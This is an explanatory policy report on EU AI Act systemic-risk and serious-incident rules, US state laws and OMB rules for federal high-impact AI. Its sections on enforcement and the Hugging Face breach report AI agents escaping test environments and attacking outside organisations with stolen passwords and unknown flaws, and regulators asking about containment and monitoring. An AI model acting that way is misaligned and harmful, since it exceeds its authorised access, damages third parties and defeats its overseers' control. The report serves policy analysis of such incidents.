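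An experiment could settle whether the risk is specific to advanced models. The company could mix posts by 500 consenting volunteers with the writing of 100,000 people, then ask both the new model and an older, weaker one to identify who wrote each volunteer's post. If the new model identifies 40% and the older one only 2%, the danger comes from the new capabilities, but if the older one already identifies 38%, the company has a good argument for excluding the risk.

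However, the code does not require this experiment. The company has to consider the information it has about its own and similar models, but it can conclude without a new test that the risk is not systemic. It then only has to explain to the AI Office how it identified risks. A signatory has to produce test results for the four listed risks, but a reasoned decision may be enough for this one. A company that suspects a test would give an awkward result therefore has a motive to rule out the risk before testing.

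The AI Office could challenge such a decision. When enforcement began, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) named threats to fundamental rights alongside the four listed risks, so a signatory that never considered those threats would have a weak defence.

### Comparison with the American states

| Part | California, New York and Illinois | EU AI Act and code |
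|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million | General-purpose models above 10^25 operations, with rare exceptions, and smaller ones the Commission designates |
| Harm | Help with weapons; autonomous cyberattacks and serious crimes; evasion of control | Harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society; four risks compulsory under the code |
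| Threshold | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident | Significant impact on the EU market, with no figure |
| Moment | Public report by deployment; periodic summaries on internal use | Under the code, lighter tests during development and a full assessment before release |
| Proof | The developer's own framework and summaries; outside audits in Illinois from 2028 | State-of-the-art evaluations with red-teaming; under the code, outside evaluators and a detailed report to the AI Office |

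The difference is clearest in the tests for hacking. California's definition counts only autonomous cyberattacks, but the EU code also covers models that make attacks easier for people, so signatories must test how much a model helps a human hacker. The EU definition also doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident, so 20,000 small frauds could count together if they relied on an ability specific to advanced models.

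The EU definition is more lenient than California's when other models provide the same dangerous help. California does not let a developer excuse dangerous information because a rival's model also provides it. In the EU, a risk is less likely to count as systemic if much weaker models give the same help. The code limits this leniency by requiring developers to address four listed risks, but the leniency still applies to all other risks.

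### Too vague, or too short?

Developers complain that the definition is too vague to tell them what to test. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) give this complaint some support in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*. They point out that the Act names a loose set of risks but not the evaluations that would provide meaningful evidence about them. They sorted 19 public benchmarks under the code's four risks and ran them on 18 models, rewording the questions and placing them in simulated work settings. Safety scores fell by 14 to 37 points when they counted each model's worst answer to a question instead of its average. Two honest companies could therefore run the same test and report very different levels of risk, depending on which score they used.

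Defenders of the Act's broad wording usually reply that a broad statute with a detailed code works better than a detailed statute, because the Commission can revise a code as models change. Companies that remain unsure can ask the AI Office before a release. This answers most of the complaint about what to test, but it helps little with deciding how much risk is acceptable. Neither the Act nor the code defines an acceptable level, and a company can follow the code carefully and later learn that the Commission disagrees with its judgment.

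Civil-society critics object that the list is too short. Legislators named discrimination and privacy in Recital 110, yet a signatory can drop either after an assessment on paper. Defenders reply that the four risks are a minimum, that specialists are scarce, and that other laws already cover discrimination and data protection. The last point is weaker than it looks because those laws mostly apply to particular uses, such as a bank's lending decisions, and seldom lead anyone to test the underlying model before hundreds of companies build on it. Requiring one inexpensive test before a signatory drops any rights risk named in the code would answer much of the objection without lengthening the compulsory list.

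### The AI Office's powers and their first use

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta has not signed, but it must still meet Article 55 by other means for any model the Act covers.

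The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, get access to a model to run its own evaluations, order a developer to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, though it describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as its first choice. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California.

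Staffing may limit how often the office tests models itself. A Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 employees, 38 of them in the AI safety team. The chapter's drafters had recommended 100 for that team. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, wants the office to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays that report, explains that the office had found the companies' voluntary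 disclosures insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies and could open formal investigations before the end of the month, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

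*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. The obstacle, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, is that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. That exclusion may cover the research prototype in the Hugging Face breach, but it would not cover GPT-5.6 Sol if OpenAI had already put that model on the EU market.

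The EU AI Act can apply to a model that its developer uses only internally. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a developer can place a model on the market by building it into a system that it puts into service. Article 3 counts a company's own use of a system in the EU as putting it into service. An exception for purely internal processes does not apply to models with systemic risk. A developer whose staff in Paris write code with an unreleased frontier model may therefore already have duties under the Act, while one that only tests the model in San Francisco probably does not.

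Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that stem from a model's development, and signatories of the code promise to test throughout it. But the code adopts the Act's definition of a model, including its exclusion for research. These provisions are easiest to reconcile if the duties cover only the development of models that later reach the market. On that reading, a developer that judged a prototype too dangerous to release would never have to report it to the AI Office, even while its researchers kept running it.

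## Serious incidents and product safety in the EU AI Act

The longest chapter of the AI Act covers "high-risk" AI systems and has little to do with systemic risk. It regulates these systems much as European law regulates lifts and medical devices, by requiring a company to show that its product works safely for its stated use before selling it. The company, called the "provider", must also report any "serious incident" after the sale. The Act also uses "serious incident" for general-purpose models, where the term fits less well.

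### Which systems are high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of what people use it for. The first case applies when EU law already requires an independent check of the product before sale and the AI is either the product itself or a "safety component" of it. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses.

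The EU narrowed its definition of "safety component" in July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows the new wording. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. A camera that stops a saw when a hand comes near the blade qualifies, but software that serves only convenience, efficiency or quality control does not. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) explains that the old definition risked classing too many systems as high-risk.

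A second new clause partly reverses that change. Software meant to improve efficiency still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people's health and safety. For example, software that sets a conveyor belt's speed to save electricity is a safety component if the wrong speed could throw a crate at a worker. The provider therefore has to study how its system might fail before it knows whether the law requires such a study.

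A system built for one of the listed uses is also exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task such as sorting job applications by date. The provider makes this judgment itself, but must record its reasons and register the system. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines with examples by February 2026. The Commission was still consulting on a draft in June, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*, and the final version was expected by the end of the year, according to Mondaq's *AI round up August 2026* (2026).

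### What a provider has to test

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider must estimate these risks for the system's intended purpose and for foreseeable misuse, then reduce them until it judges the remaining risk acceptable. It must also test the system before sale, against measures and thresholds it has set in advance. Article 15 requires the system to be suitably accurate, secure against attack and robust, meaning able to keep working despite errors, faults and unusual inputs.

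A hypothetical company sells software for finding fractures in adults' X-rays. It sets a target of finding 95% of fractures and collects 2,000 test images from hospitals like those of its customers. Of these, 200 show a fracture, and the software finds 190, exactly enough to pass. But all 10 fractures it missed were among the 40 imaged on portable scanners, so it missed a quarter of those. A robustness test that compared scanners would expose this. The company could then improve the software or tell hospitals not to use it with portable scanners.

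The second remedy, narrowing the intended purpose, is cheaper, and it is available because the provider writes that purpose. A company that sells its software for adults only does not have to prove the same accuracy for children, although it should consider that a busy doctor may use it on a child anyway. Narrowing the purpose is sometimes the honest response to a bad test result, but a provider can also use it to avoid running a test that might go badly.

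The provider then goes through a conformity assessment to show formally that the system meets the Act's requirements. For products such as medical devices, an outside body takes part. Most providers of AI for the listed uses, including hiring, assess their own systems. The Act also lets manufacturers combine these tests with those that product law already requires.

The fracture software should find as many fractures as possible, so a high score in a product test is a good result, and radiologists can say which answers are right. A high score in a test of a general-purpose model's hacking ability suggests that the model could be dangerous, and the tester has to imagine what a skilled criminal might do with it. A general-purpose model also has no single intended purpose, so a product tester has little to measure it against until somebody builds it into a product.

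The two kinds of test therefore find different faults. A company that builds a CV-screening tool on a general-purpose model might discover that the tool gives women lower ratings, but it has no reason to check whether the underlying model can write malware. The model's developer will test for malware but may never test how the model performs in hiring.

Product rules also cover ordinary errors, such as a model misreading a sensor in a chemical plant, which California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes. If the model is a safety component of equipment that requires third-party assessment, preventing such errors is a main purpose of testing under the AI Act, which sets no minimum number of deaths.

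### The new dates

The AI Act does not yet require any of these tests. The duties for the listed uses were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation took effect six days earlier and postponed them. The European Commission gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in general and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

The European Parliament and Council of the EU blame the delay on late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. This is a fair reason to delay some tests. Without a standard, the fracture company cannot know how blurred an X-ray its software must be able to read, and it might have to repeat expensive work. The reason is weaker for hiring, where a provider can already compare error rates for men and women. Medical device law still requires evidence of safety during the delay, but laws against discrimination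 seldom require a test before sale. The delay therefore probably does more harm in hiring and credit than in hospitals.

### What counts as a serious incident

Under Article 3(49), an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" is serious if it causes one of the following, whether directly or indirectly:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
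- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A single death counts as a serious incident under the EU AI Act, and so does unlawful discrimination by a hiring tool, even if nobody is physically hurt. But the definition relies heavily on the word "serious". DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism that many of the terms are vague or undefined, which makes it hard to build a reporting process around them.

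According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, the provider of a high-risk system must notify the national authority of a serious incident once it has established that the system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. It has at most 15 days after learning of the incident, or 10 if someone has died. The limit is 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, roughly a breach that harms people across several EU countries. Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that the provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. The authority then has 7 days to take appropriate measures, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73*.

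The word "indirectly" matters because AI often harms people through somebody else's decision. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) counts such cases, including one in which an AI system analyses a medical image wrongly, a doctor relies on the analysis and chooses the wrong diagnosis or treatment, and the patient suffers harm. The provider must still report the incident, even though the doctor made the final decision. To notice such incidents, the provider has to learn what happened to patients afterwards, which the software's logs do not record.

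The example illustrates causation well, but harm to a patient would not usually lead to a report under Article 73. For medical devices, the article limits reports to breaches of fundamental rights, because device law already requires manufacturers to report injuries.

The draft also clarifies "serious" slightly. According to Taylor Wessing, whether property damage is serious under the draft depends on how significant the property is and whether the damage is permanent. For environmental damage, the draft refers to existing EU directives on irreversible or long-lasting damage to ecosystems.

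The guidance still appears to be a draft. The Act required it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission did not publish the draft until that September and took comments until 7 November. In *European Commission publishes draft guidance*, Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026. The postponement of the rules for high-risk systems has made the guidance much less urgent, since Article 73 covers only those systems and probably has little practical effect until the rules begin.

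### Reports about models

Since August 2025, Article 55 has separately required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". But the definition of a serious incident refers only to AI systems, and the Act treats a model as one component of a system. For example, GPT-5.6 is a model, and a chatbot that combines it with a user interface is a system. Read literally, the definition might not cover harm that a model caused before anyone had built it into a system. Article 55 also gives no deadline in days, and the draft guidance does not deal with it.

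The EU's code of practice and a reporting template from the Commission fill most of this gap. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, sets out the time limits, which mostly follow Article 73.

| Event | Article 73, for high-risk systems | Code of practice, for models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
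| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights and cyberattacks | No separate category | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

The developer must then send an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. It may group similar incidents if it meets the deadline for the earliest one. act legal would have expected the template to include a clear field for whether a report is the first, an update or the final one.

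The five-day category is the most important addition because it makes a cyberattack reportable even if nobody dies and no power station stops working. California requires a developer to report the theft of its model's weights only once someone is injured.

The code is voluntary, though, and cannot change the statute. A developer that has not signed it, such as Meta, could argue that a stolen model is not a malfunctioning system and that the theft has not yet led to any of the four harms the Act lists. The first argument is weak. If incidents involving models never counted, the reporting duty in Article 55 would have almost no purpose, and European courts tend to avoid readings that leave a provision without one. An AI agent is also usually a system in the ordinary sense, because it combines a model with tools and instructions. The second argument is stronger because the list of harms does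 not mention cybersecurity.

### Was the Hugging Face breach a serious incident?

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into Hugging Face. It is uncertain whether this counts as a serious incident under the Act's list. Nobody died, and nobody has reported an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The breach may have infringed data protection law, which protects a fundamental right, if the five customer datasets that the agents accessed contained Europeans' personal data. Hugging Face also had to spend money on its response, but that alone is weak evidence of serious harm to property if permanence matters as much as the draft guidance suggests.

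The code is much clearer. The models used previously unknown software flaws and stolen passwords to get into Hugging Face's servers (Faegre Drinker, 2026). That is a cyberattack in any ordinary sense of the word, so OpenAI, which has signed the code, had five days to report it after learning that its models were involved.

OpenAI did send the AI Office a report that California's law apparently did not require. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported in September that the company had filed no incident report about RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers said that OpenAI agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted attack.

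OpenAI also filed no report about a German-language website that its agents had used as an improvised discussion forum. Euractiv suggests that the company may be reading "serious incident" fairly narrowly. That reading is reasonable if the agents only downloaded public files from RubyGems. Even if they tried to break in and failed, the Act probably required no report, because a harmless attempt leads to none of the listed results. The code's "serious cybersecurity breach" might not cover a failed attempt either. The European rules therefore have a gap for near misses, as California's do, though a smaller one.

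### The exemption for research and testing

Even a serious incident may fall outside the Act if it happened during research. One of the two exemptions in Article 2 covers models that a company develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". OpenAI has some claim to this exemption because it stated that it never meant to release the prototype. But a court may doubt that testing at a company that sells AI is purely scientific, especially when the same test includes a commercial model.

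The other, broader exemption covers "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market or into service. The exemption therefore probably covered the prototype, unless OpenAI's staff in Europe were already using the prototype in their work. It could not cover GPT-5.6 Sol if the limited launch in late June had already reached customers in the EU.

The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, in order to gather reliable data. It is hard to argue that OpenAI's test met this definition once the models reached the internet, because OpenAI had planned a closed test. On this reading, a company may have no duties under the Act when its unreleased model escapes and attacks strangers, although it would have duties if it deliberately tried out an unreleased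 delivery robot on a public street.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The breach involved two models, one of them a prototype. If the prototype had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a good argument for not reporting the breach, even though the damage to Hugging Face would have been the same.

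Without the exemption, researchers might have to treat every failed experiment as a regulated product, and a small company could need legal advice before it trained anything. But that reasoning holds only if an unfinished model affects nobody except its developers. Legislators could keep the exemption for duties such as product testing and still require a report whenever a model under test gains unauthorised access to someone else's computers. This would burden few researchers, since most experiments never come close to gaining such access.

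### The Commission's inquiries

The Commission began by sending questions to several developers in late August, reportedly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to Mondaq, it asked how each company tests models for cybersecurity risks, how it prevents them from taking unapproved actions, and what it does when a model breaks out of its test environment. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission also asked about copyright.

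On 9 October the Commission held a special meeting of its scientific panel of independent experts. The subjects were loss of control, how well developers can monitor their models, and AI that improves itself, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. Constantin reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told the panel that the requests were about whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The same day, she said the existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). That view will be hard to maintain if the research exemption covers the agents that caused the most concern.

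That month the Commission also sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the summer's breaches. Anthropic had disclosed that a Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Stanciuc, citing a Bloomberg report, writes that the Commission wanted more detail about both companies' incidents and asked whether the incidents had affected organisations based in the EU. Whether the Act applies depends on where a company offers its model, not on where the victims are, but a European victim would make it easier to show a breach of rights that EU law protects.

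By 6 December 2026 the Commission had opened no formal investigation of either company. Bloomberg's sources said that the decision could slip to January.

The sources also described a possible legal argument that the incidents could show a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission could make this argument without proving that a serious incident took place or that a company reported it late. It would still have to overcome the research exemption, and would probably have the best chance with models that the companies had already released or were preparing to release in Europe.

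The Commission would handle a formal case under rules that took effect on 10 August. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* explains that the rules cover how the Commission opens and closes a case, and how a company sees the file and answers preliminary findings in writing. They also set out how developers must give access to a model for evaluation and how the Commission appoints independent experts.

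The inquiries may affect testing before any case ends. A developer that expects questions about containment has a reason to red-team the test environment itself, for instance by having security engineers look for a way out before testing a model with strong hacking skills there. Article 55 does not mention this test, but a company that had run it could give the AI Office a much better answer.

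## High-impact AI in US federal agencies

Whether US federal agencies must test an AI system depends on what they use it for, as under the EU's rules on high-risk systems. The same language model can be exempt when an official uses it to draft an email but need testing when the official uses it to decide who gets a pension. This rule comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and programmes. The rule has no compute threshold, and OMB told agencies not to exclude any system for being too simple.

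### From two categories to one

OMB issued the first version, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10), in March 2024. It had two categories. AI was "rights-impacting" if its output served as "a principal basis" for a decision about a particular person or organisation, with a significant effect on their civil rights, equal opportunities or access to important public services. A tool that scored loan applicants would fit this definition. AI was "safety-impacting" if its output produced an action, or was a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. This category included tools that controlled the gates of a dam.

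On 3 April 2025 OMB replaced this memorandum with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which has a single category. AI is "high-impact" when its output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on any of these:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
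- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including classified information

M-25-21 also lists 15 kinds of AI use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, such as diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, screening applicants for federal jobs and deciding requests for benefits. It omits several uses that were on the 2024 list, including detecting emotions and making recommendations about child custody.

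The 2024 and current definitions both use the words "a principal basis", but the presumption for listed uses has changed. In 2024, an agency had to presume that a listed use was covered if the AI would significantly influence the outcome. Now it has to do so only if the AI serves as a principal basis for the decision. The definition already includes that test, so the list adds little. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) instead describes the change as a move from AI that could "control or significantly influence" outcomes to AI that is "the principal basis" for them.

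M-25-21 also made it easier to take a listed use out of the category. Under M-24-10, an agency's chief AI officer had to make that decision personally, based on a documented risk assessment, and report it to OMB within 30 days. Under M-25-21, another official can make the decision by notifying the chief AI officer in writing, and OMB sees the document only if it asks. The agency must still publish a summary of its reasons.

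### The minimum practices and the supplier's part

An agency must apply seven minimum practices to a high-impact use or stop using the AI. Two of them are training the staff who operate the system and giving users and the public a way to provide feedback. The other five affect suppliers more.

| Practice | What the agency must do | What it needs from the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Run tests that reflect expected real-world results, and plan how to reduce risks | Access to the system, or the results of running the agency's test data |
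| Impact assessment | Document the purpose, data, costs and effects on rights, with a review by someone in the agency who did not help develop the system | A description of the data and of what the model can do |
| Monitoring | Look for worse performance, security problems and possible breaches of the law | Regular access for new tests, for instance every quarter |
| Human oversight | Provide oversight that suits the use and, where practicable, a fail-safe | Controls that let staff override or stop the system |
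| Appeals | Give affected people a timely human review, where appropriate | A record of what the system produced in each case |

The entries for oversight and appeals list what an agency would reasonably need from suppliers, because neither M-25-21 nor the accompanying purchasing memorandum specifies what suppliers must provide for those two practices.

The purchasing memorandum, M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), requires an agency to judge whether a system is likely to have high-impact uses before it asks for bids. When practicable, the agency must tell bidders if such uses are likely, and it must say which documents it will need from them. The contract must ensure compliance with the minimum practices and give the agency the means to test the system regularly.

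For independent evaluations, the agency must use test data that it has defined itself. The supplier should not be able to see this data, which should resemble the data the system will process in use. A supplier that had the test questions could train its model to answer them. The agency may let the supplier run the tests instead, but it must oversee them closely and, if practicable, get results detailed enough for someone else to reproduce.

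These terms apply to contracts whose bidding opened on or after 30 September 2025, and to older contracts that an agency renews after that date. They do not cover common commercial products with minor AI features, such as a word processor that corrects grammar. A footnote in M-25-22 paraphrases the definition of high-impact AI as "the primary basis" for a decision, but the wording in M-25-21 is "a principal basis". A decision can have several principal bases but only one primary basis, so a purchasing officer who relied on the footnote would require tests less often.

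The practices set no pass mark. M-24-10 told agencies not to use a system unless tests showed that it would bring the expected benefits and that its risks were sufficiently reduced. It also required them to check whether rights-impacting AI performed significantly worse for some demographic groups. M-25-21 instead requires an official to sign a statement accepting the risk, and it does not expressly require a comparison between groups. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) points out that M-25-21 also dropped the right to opt out of AI-enabled decisions. An agency must take steps to fix any harmful failure its monitoring reveals, but the monitoring practice does not require it to report the incident to OMB or anyone else.

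### A model that summarises benefit claims

Suppose an agency buys a language model to condense 150-page disability claim files into one-page summaries, and an official then decides whether to pay each claim. Deciding requests for benefits is on the list of uses presumed to be high-impact, and the official's involvement does not exempt the system, because a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. But OMB says in a footnote to M-25-21 that AI can be part of such a process without being high-impact if its output does not actually "serve as a principal basis for" the decision.

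The agency can therefore argue that officials base their decisions on the medical evidence and use the summary only to find things in the file. Whether that is true depends on how often they read the whole file. Say the agency decides 10,000 claims a year, and the model leaves an important doctor's letter out of 3% of its summaries, or 300. If officials read the whole file in 90% of cases, they will decide about 30 claims without seeing the letter. If they read it in only 10%, they will decide about 270 that way, and the summary is a principal basis for most of their decisions.

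If the agency classes the summariser as high-impact, it must test the tool before use. It might run the model on 500 old claims, ask experienced officials to look for missing or invented evidence, and check whether errors are more common in handwritten files. If the agency decides that the summary is not a principal basis for its decisions on claims, M-25-21 does not require this testing. Under M-25-22, the agency should still try out bidders' products as far as practicable.

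The agency could settle the question by giving officials summaries that omit one decisive document and counting how many notice. But M-25-21 does not require such evidence, so a written explanation is enough. OMB accepts in the same memorandum that risks can arise even where AI "merely informs" a decision, but it attaches no duty to such cases. Under M-24-10, the summariser would at least have been presumed rights-impacting if it significantly influenced decisions.

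Agencies sometimes classify AI summarisers as high-impact. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) listed "Summarization of Clinical Data" among its high-impact uses, according to GovExec (2026).

### What agencies put on their lists

Most agencies must publish an annual inventory of their AI uses, though the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies are exempt. Brookings counted 445 high-impact uses in the 2025 inventories (12.3% of the total). In 2024, agencies listed 351 uses (16.5%) as rights-impacting or safety-impacting. The share fell because agencies reported far more uses overall.

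The number of high-impact uses varies widely between agencies. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a tally of OMB's data, shows 215 at VA and 114 at the Department of Justice, but only 2 out of 447 at the Department of Health and Human Services and 1 out of 425 at NASA. A plausible explanation for NASA's figure is that most of its AI is still in research. The health department's figure is harder to explain, since patient diagnosis and the allocation of care under public insurance are both on the list of uses presumed to be high-impact.

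Agencies also listed 110 uses that they had presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years. Of those that had been in one of the 2024 categories, 175 became high-impact and 32 did not, including nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Eight uses that had not been in a 2024 category became high-impact. Agencies do use the "principal basis" wording to avoid the minimum practices, but most of the riskier uses that Brookings could trace were classified as high-impact.

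### Extensions, waivers and the April 2026 deadline

M-24-10 gave agencies until 1 December 2024 to complete the practices and allowed extensions of up to a year. OMB granted extensions for 206 uses, according to BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024*. Before a full-year extension could run out, OMB replaced the memorandum and set a new deadline of 3 April 2026. An agency with a full-year extension could therefore run a risky system for two years after the first memorandum without having to complete the practices.

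A chief AI officer can also waive a practice if it would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". This standard has the same wording as the one in M-24-10, though Langevin considers the new one more permissive. The new exemption for pilot projects of limited scale and duration more clearly loosens the requirements.

Waivers are rare. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found one at the Department of Energy, for a document search tool that the department did not class as high-impact. An agency has little reason to seek a waiver, because deciding that a use is not high-impact is easier and exempts it from all seven practices. A waiver requires a risk assessment of the specific system, a report to OMB within 30 days and a new certification every year, and it exempts the system only from the practices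 that the officer chooses to waive.

FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done by the deadline. VA had filled in the compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that did not meet the requirements. NASA told FedScoop its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that the independent review was incomplete. The Department of Energy relabelled both of its deployed high-impact uses, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, as not high-impact. The Departments of Justice and Homeland Security were among the agencies that had posted no update. Homeland Security was then using Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people from photographs agents take of them.

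Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards. In OMB's consolidated data, agencies reported completed pre-deployment testing for only 45 of the 445 high-impact uses and an established appeal process for 16. They left the testing field blank for 318 uses. Agencies may have run tests they did not report, and many of these systems were not yet in use. But the public and the people these systems affect cannot tell which ones agencies have tested.

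### What the inspectors general found

Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, have begun to check whether agencies are complying. The Department of Agriculture's inspector general found that the department had not put the minimum practices in place by the April deadline and had prioritized adopting AI over governing it, MeriTalk reported. USDA OIG's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) includes a recommendation on how the department assesses whether AI uses are high-impact.

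Two audits followed in September. The Treasury's tax inspector general found that the Internal Revenue Service did not consistently track its data quality checks for high-impact models (Bracken, 2026, *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*). In some cases the service had not yet assessed the risks (Cohn, 2026, *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*). The Small Business Administration had listed no high-impact uses, and its inspector general told it to classify such uses better (Bracken, 2026, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*). These audits mostly examine records and procedures, so they can show that an agency skipped a step but seldom show whether a system works.

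### Classification as a way out of testing

The argument for testing AI by use is that harm depends on context. Leaving out 3% of the important facts hardly matters in staff meeting minutes but matters a great deal in a disability claim. The model's developer cannot measure that harm without the agency's files and some knowledge of how its staff work. A definition based on use also covers a single claimant whom an agency wrongly refuses, while California's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 casualties.

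The main objection is that the agency that wants to use a system also decides whether that system needs testing. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings called the principal-basis test "extremely narrow" in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that the wording may confuse some officials and give others a loophole. She thinks it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process.

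Friedler's question would certainly cover the summariser, but it would also cover the search tool that finds the claimant's file, and agencies that cannot finish the paperwork for 445 uses would struggle with thousands. A less demanding change would keep the principal-basis test but require evidence, such as logs of how often officials open the full file, before an agency could exempt a listed use. According to Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, Canada requires a transparent process of risk scoring and impact assessment for automated systems that make administrative decisions, so less depends on how one official reads a phrase. Neither change would help much with the larger gap in the figures, the missing information about uses that agencies already accept as high-impact.

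General chatbots are the hardest systems to classify, because their use can change with each question staff type. An OMB official said that more than three quarters of the major agencies had given at least 10,000 employees a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Copilot in 2025. The Department of Energy's new label for Copilot is reasonable if people use it to edit emails, but not if a manager asks it whom to dismiss. FedScoop reported that clinical staff at VA were already using AI chat tools in high-impact ways that the department's leaders did not acknowledge, and that the department's inspector general concluded that risk management was insufficient. The purchasing rules on Unbiased AI avoid this difficulty because they apply to the language model, whatever staff use it for.

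## Unbiased AI and lawful use in US government contracts

When a US agency buys a language model, the contract must address whether the model is truthful and politically neutral, even if staff will only use it to edit emails. The rule targets false or slanted answers, which may never injure anyone. During 2026 the government also fought a supplier over another contract term, the supplier's right to forbid certain uses of its model.

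### Two principles and four documents

Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on 23 July 2025. In the order, which the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) reproduces, he complained that one AI model had changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Founding Fathers when users asked for pictures. He told agencies to buy only language models developed in accordance with two Unbiased AI Principles:

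- **Truth-seeking:** the model answers factual questions truthfully, gives priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and admits uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality:** the model is a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

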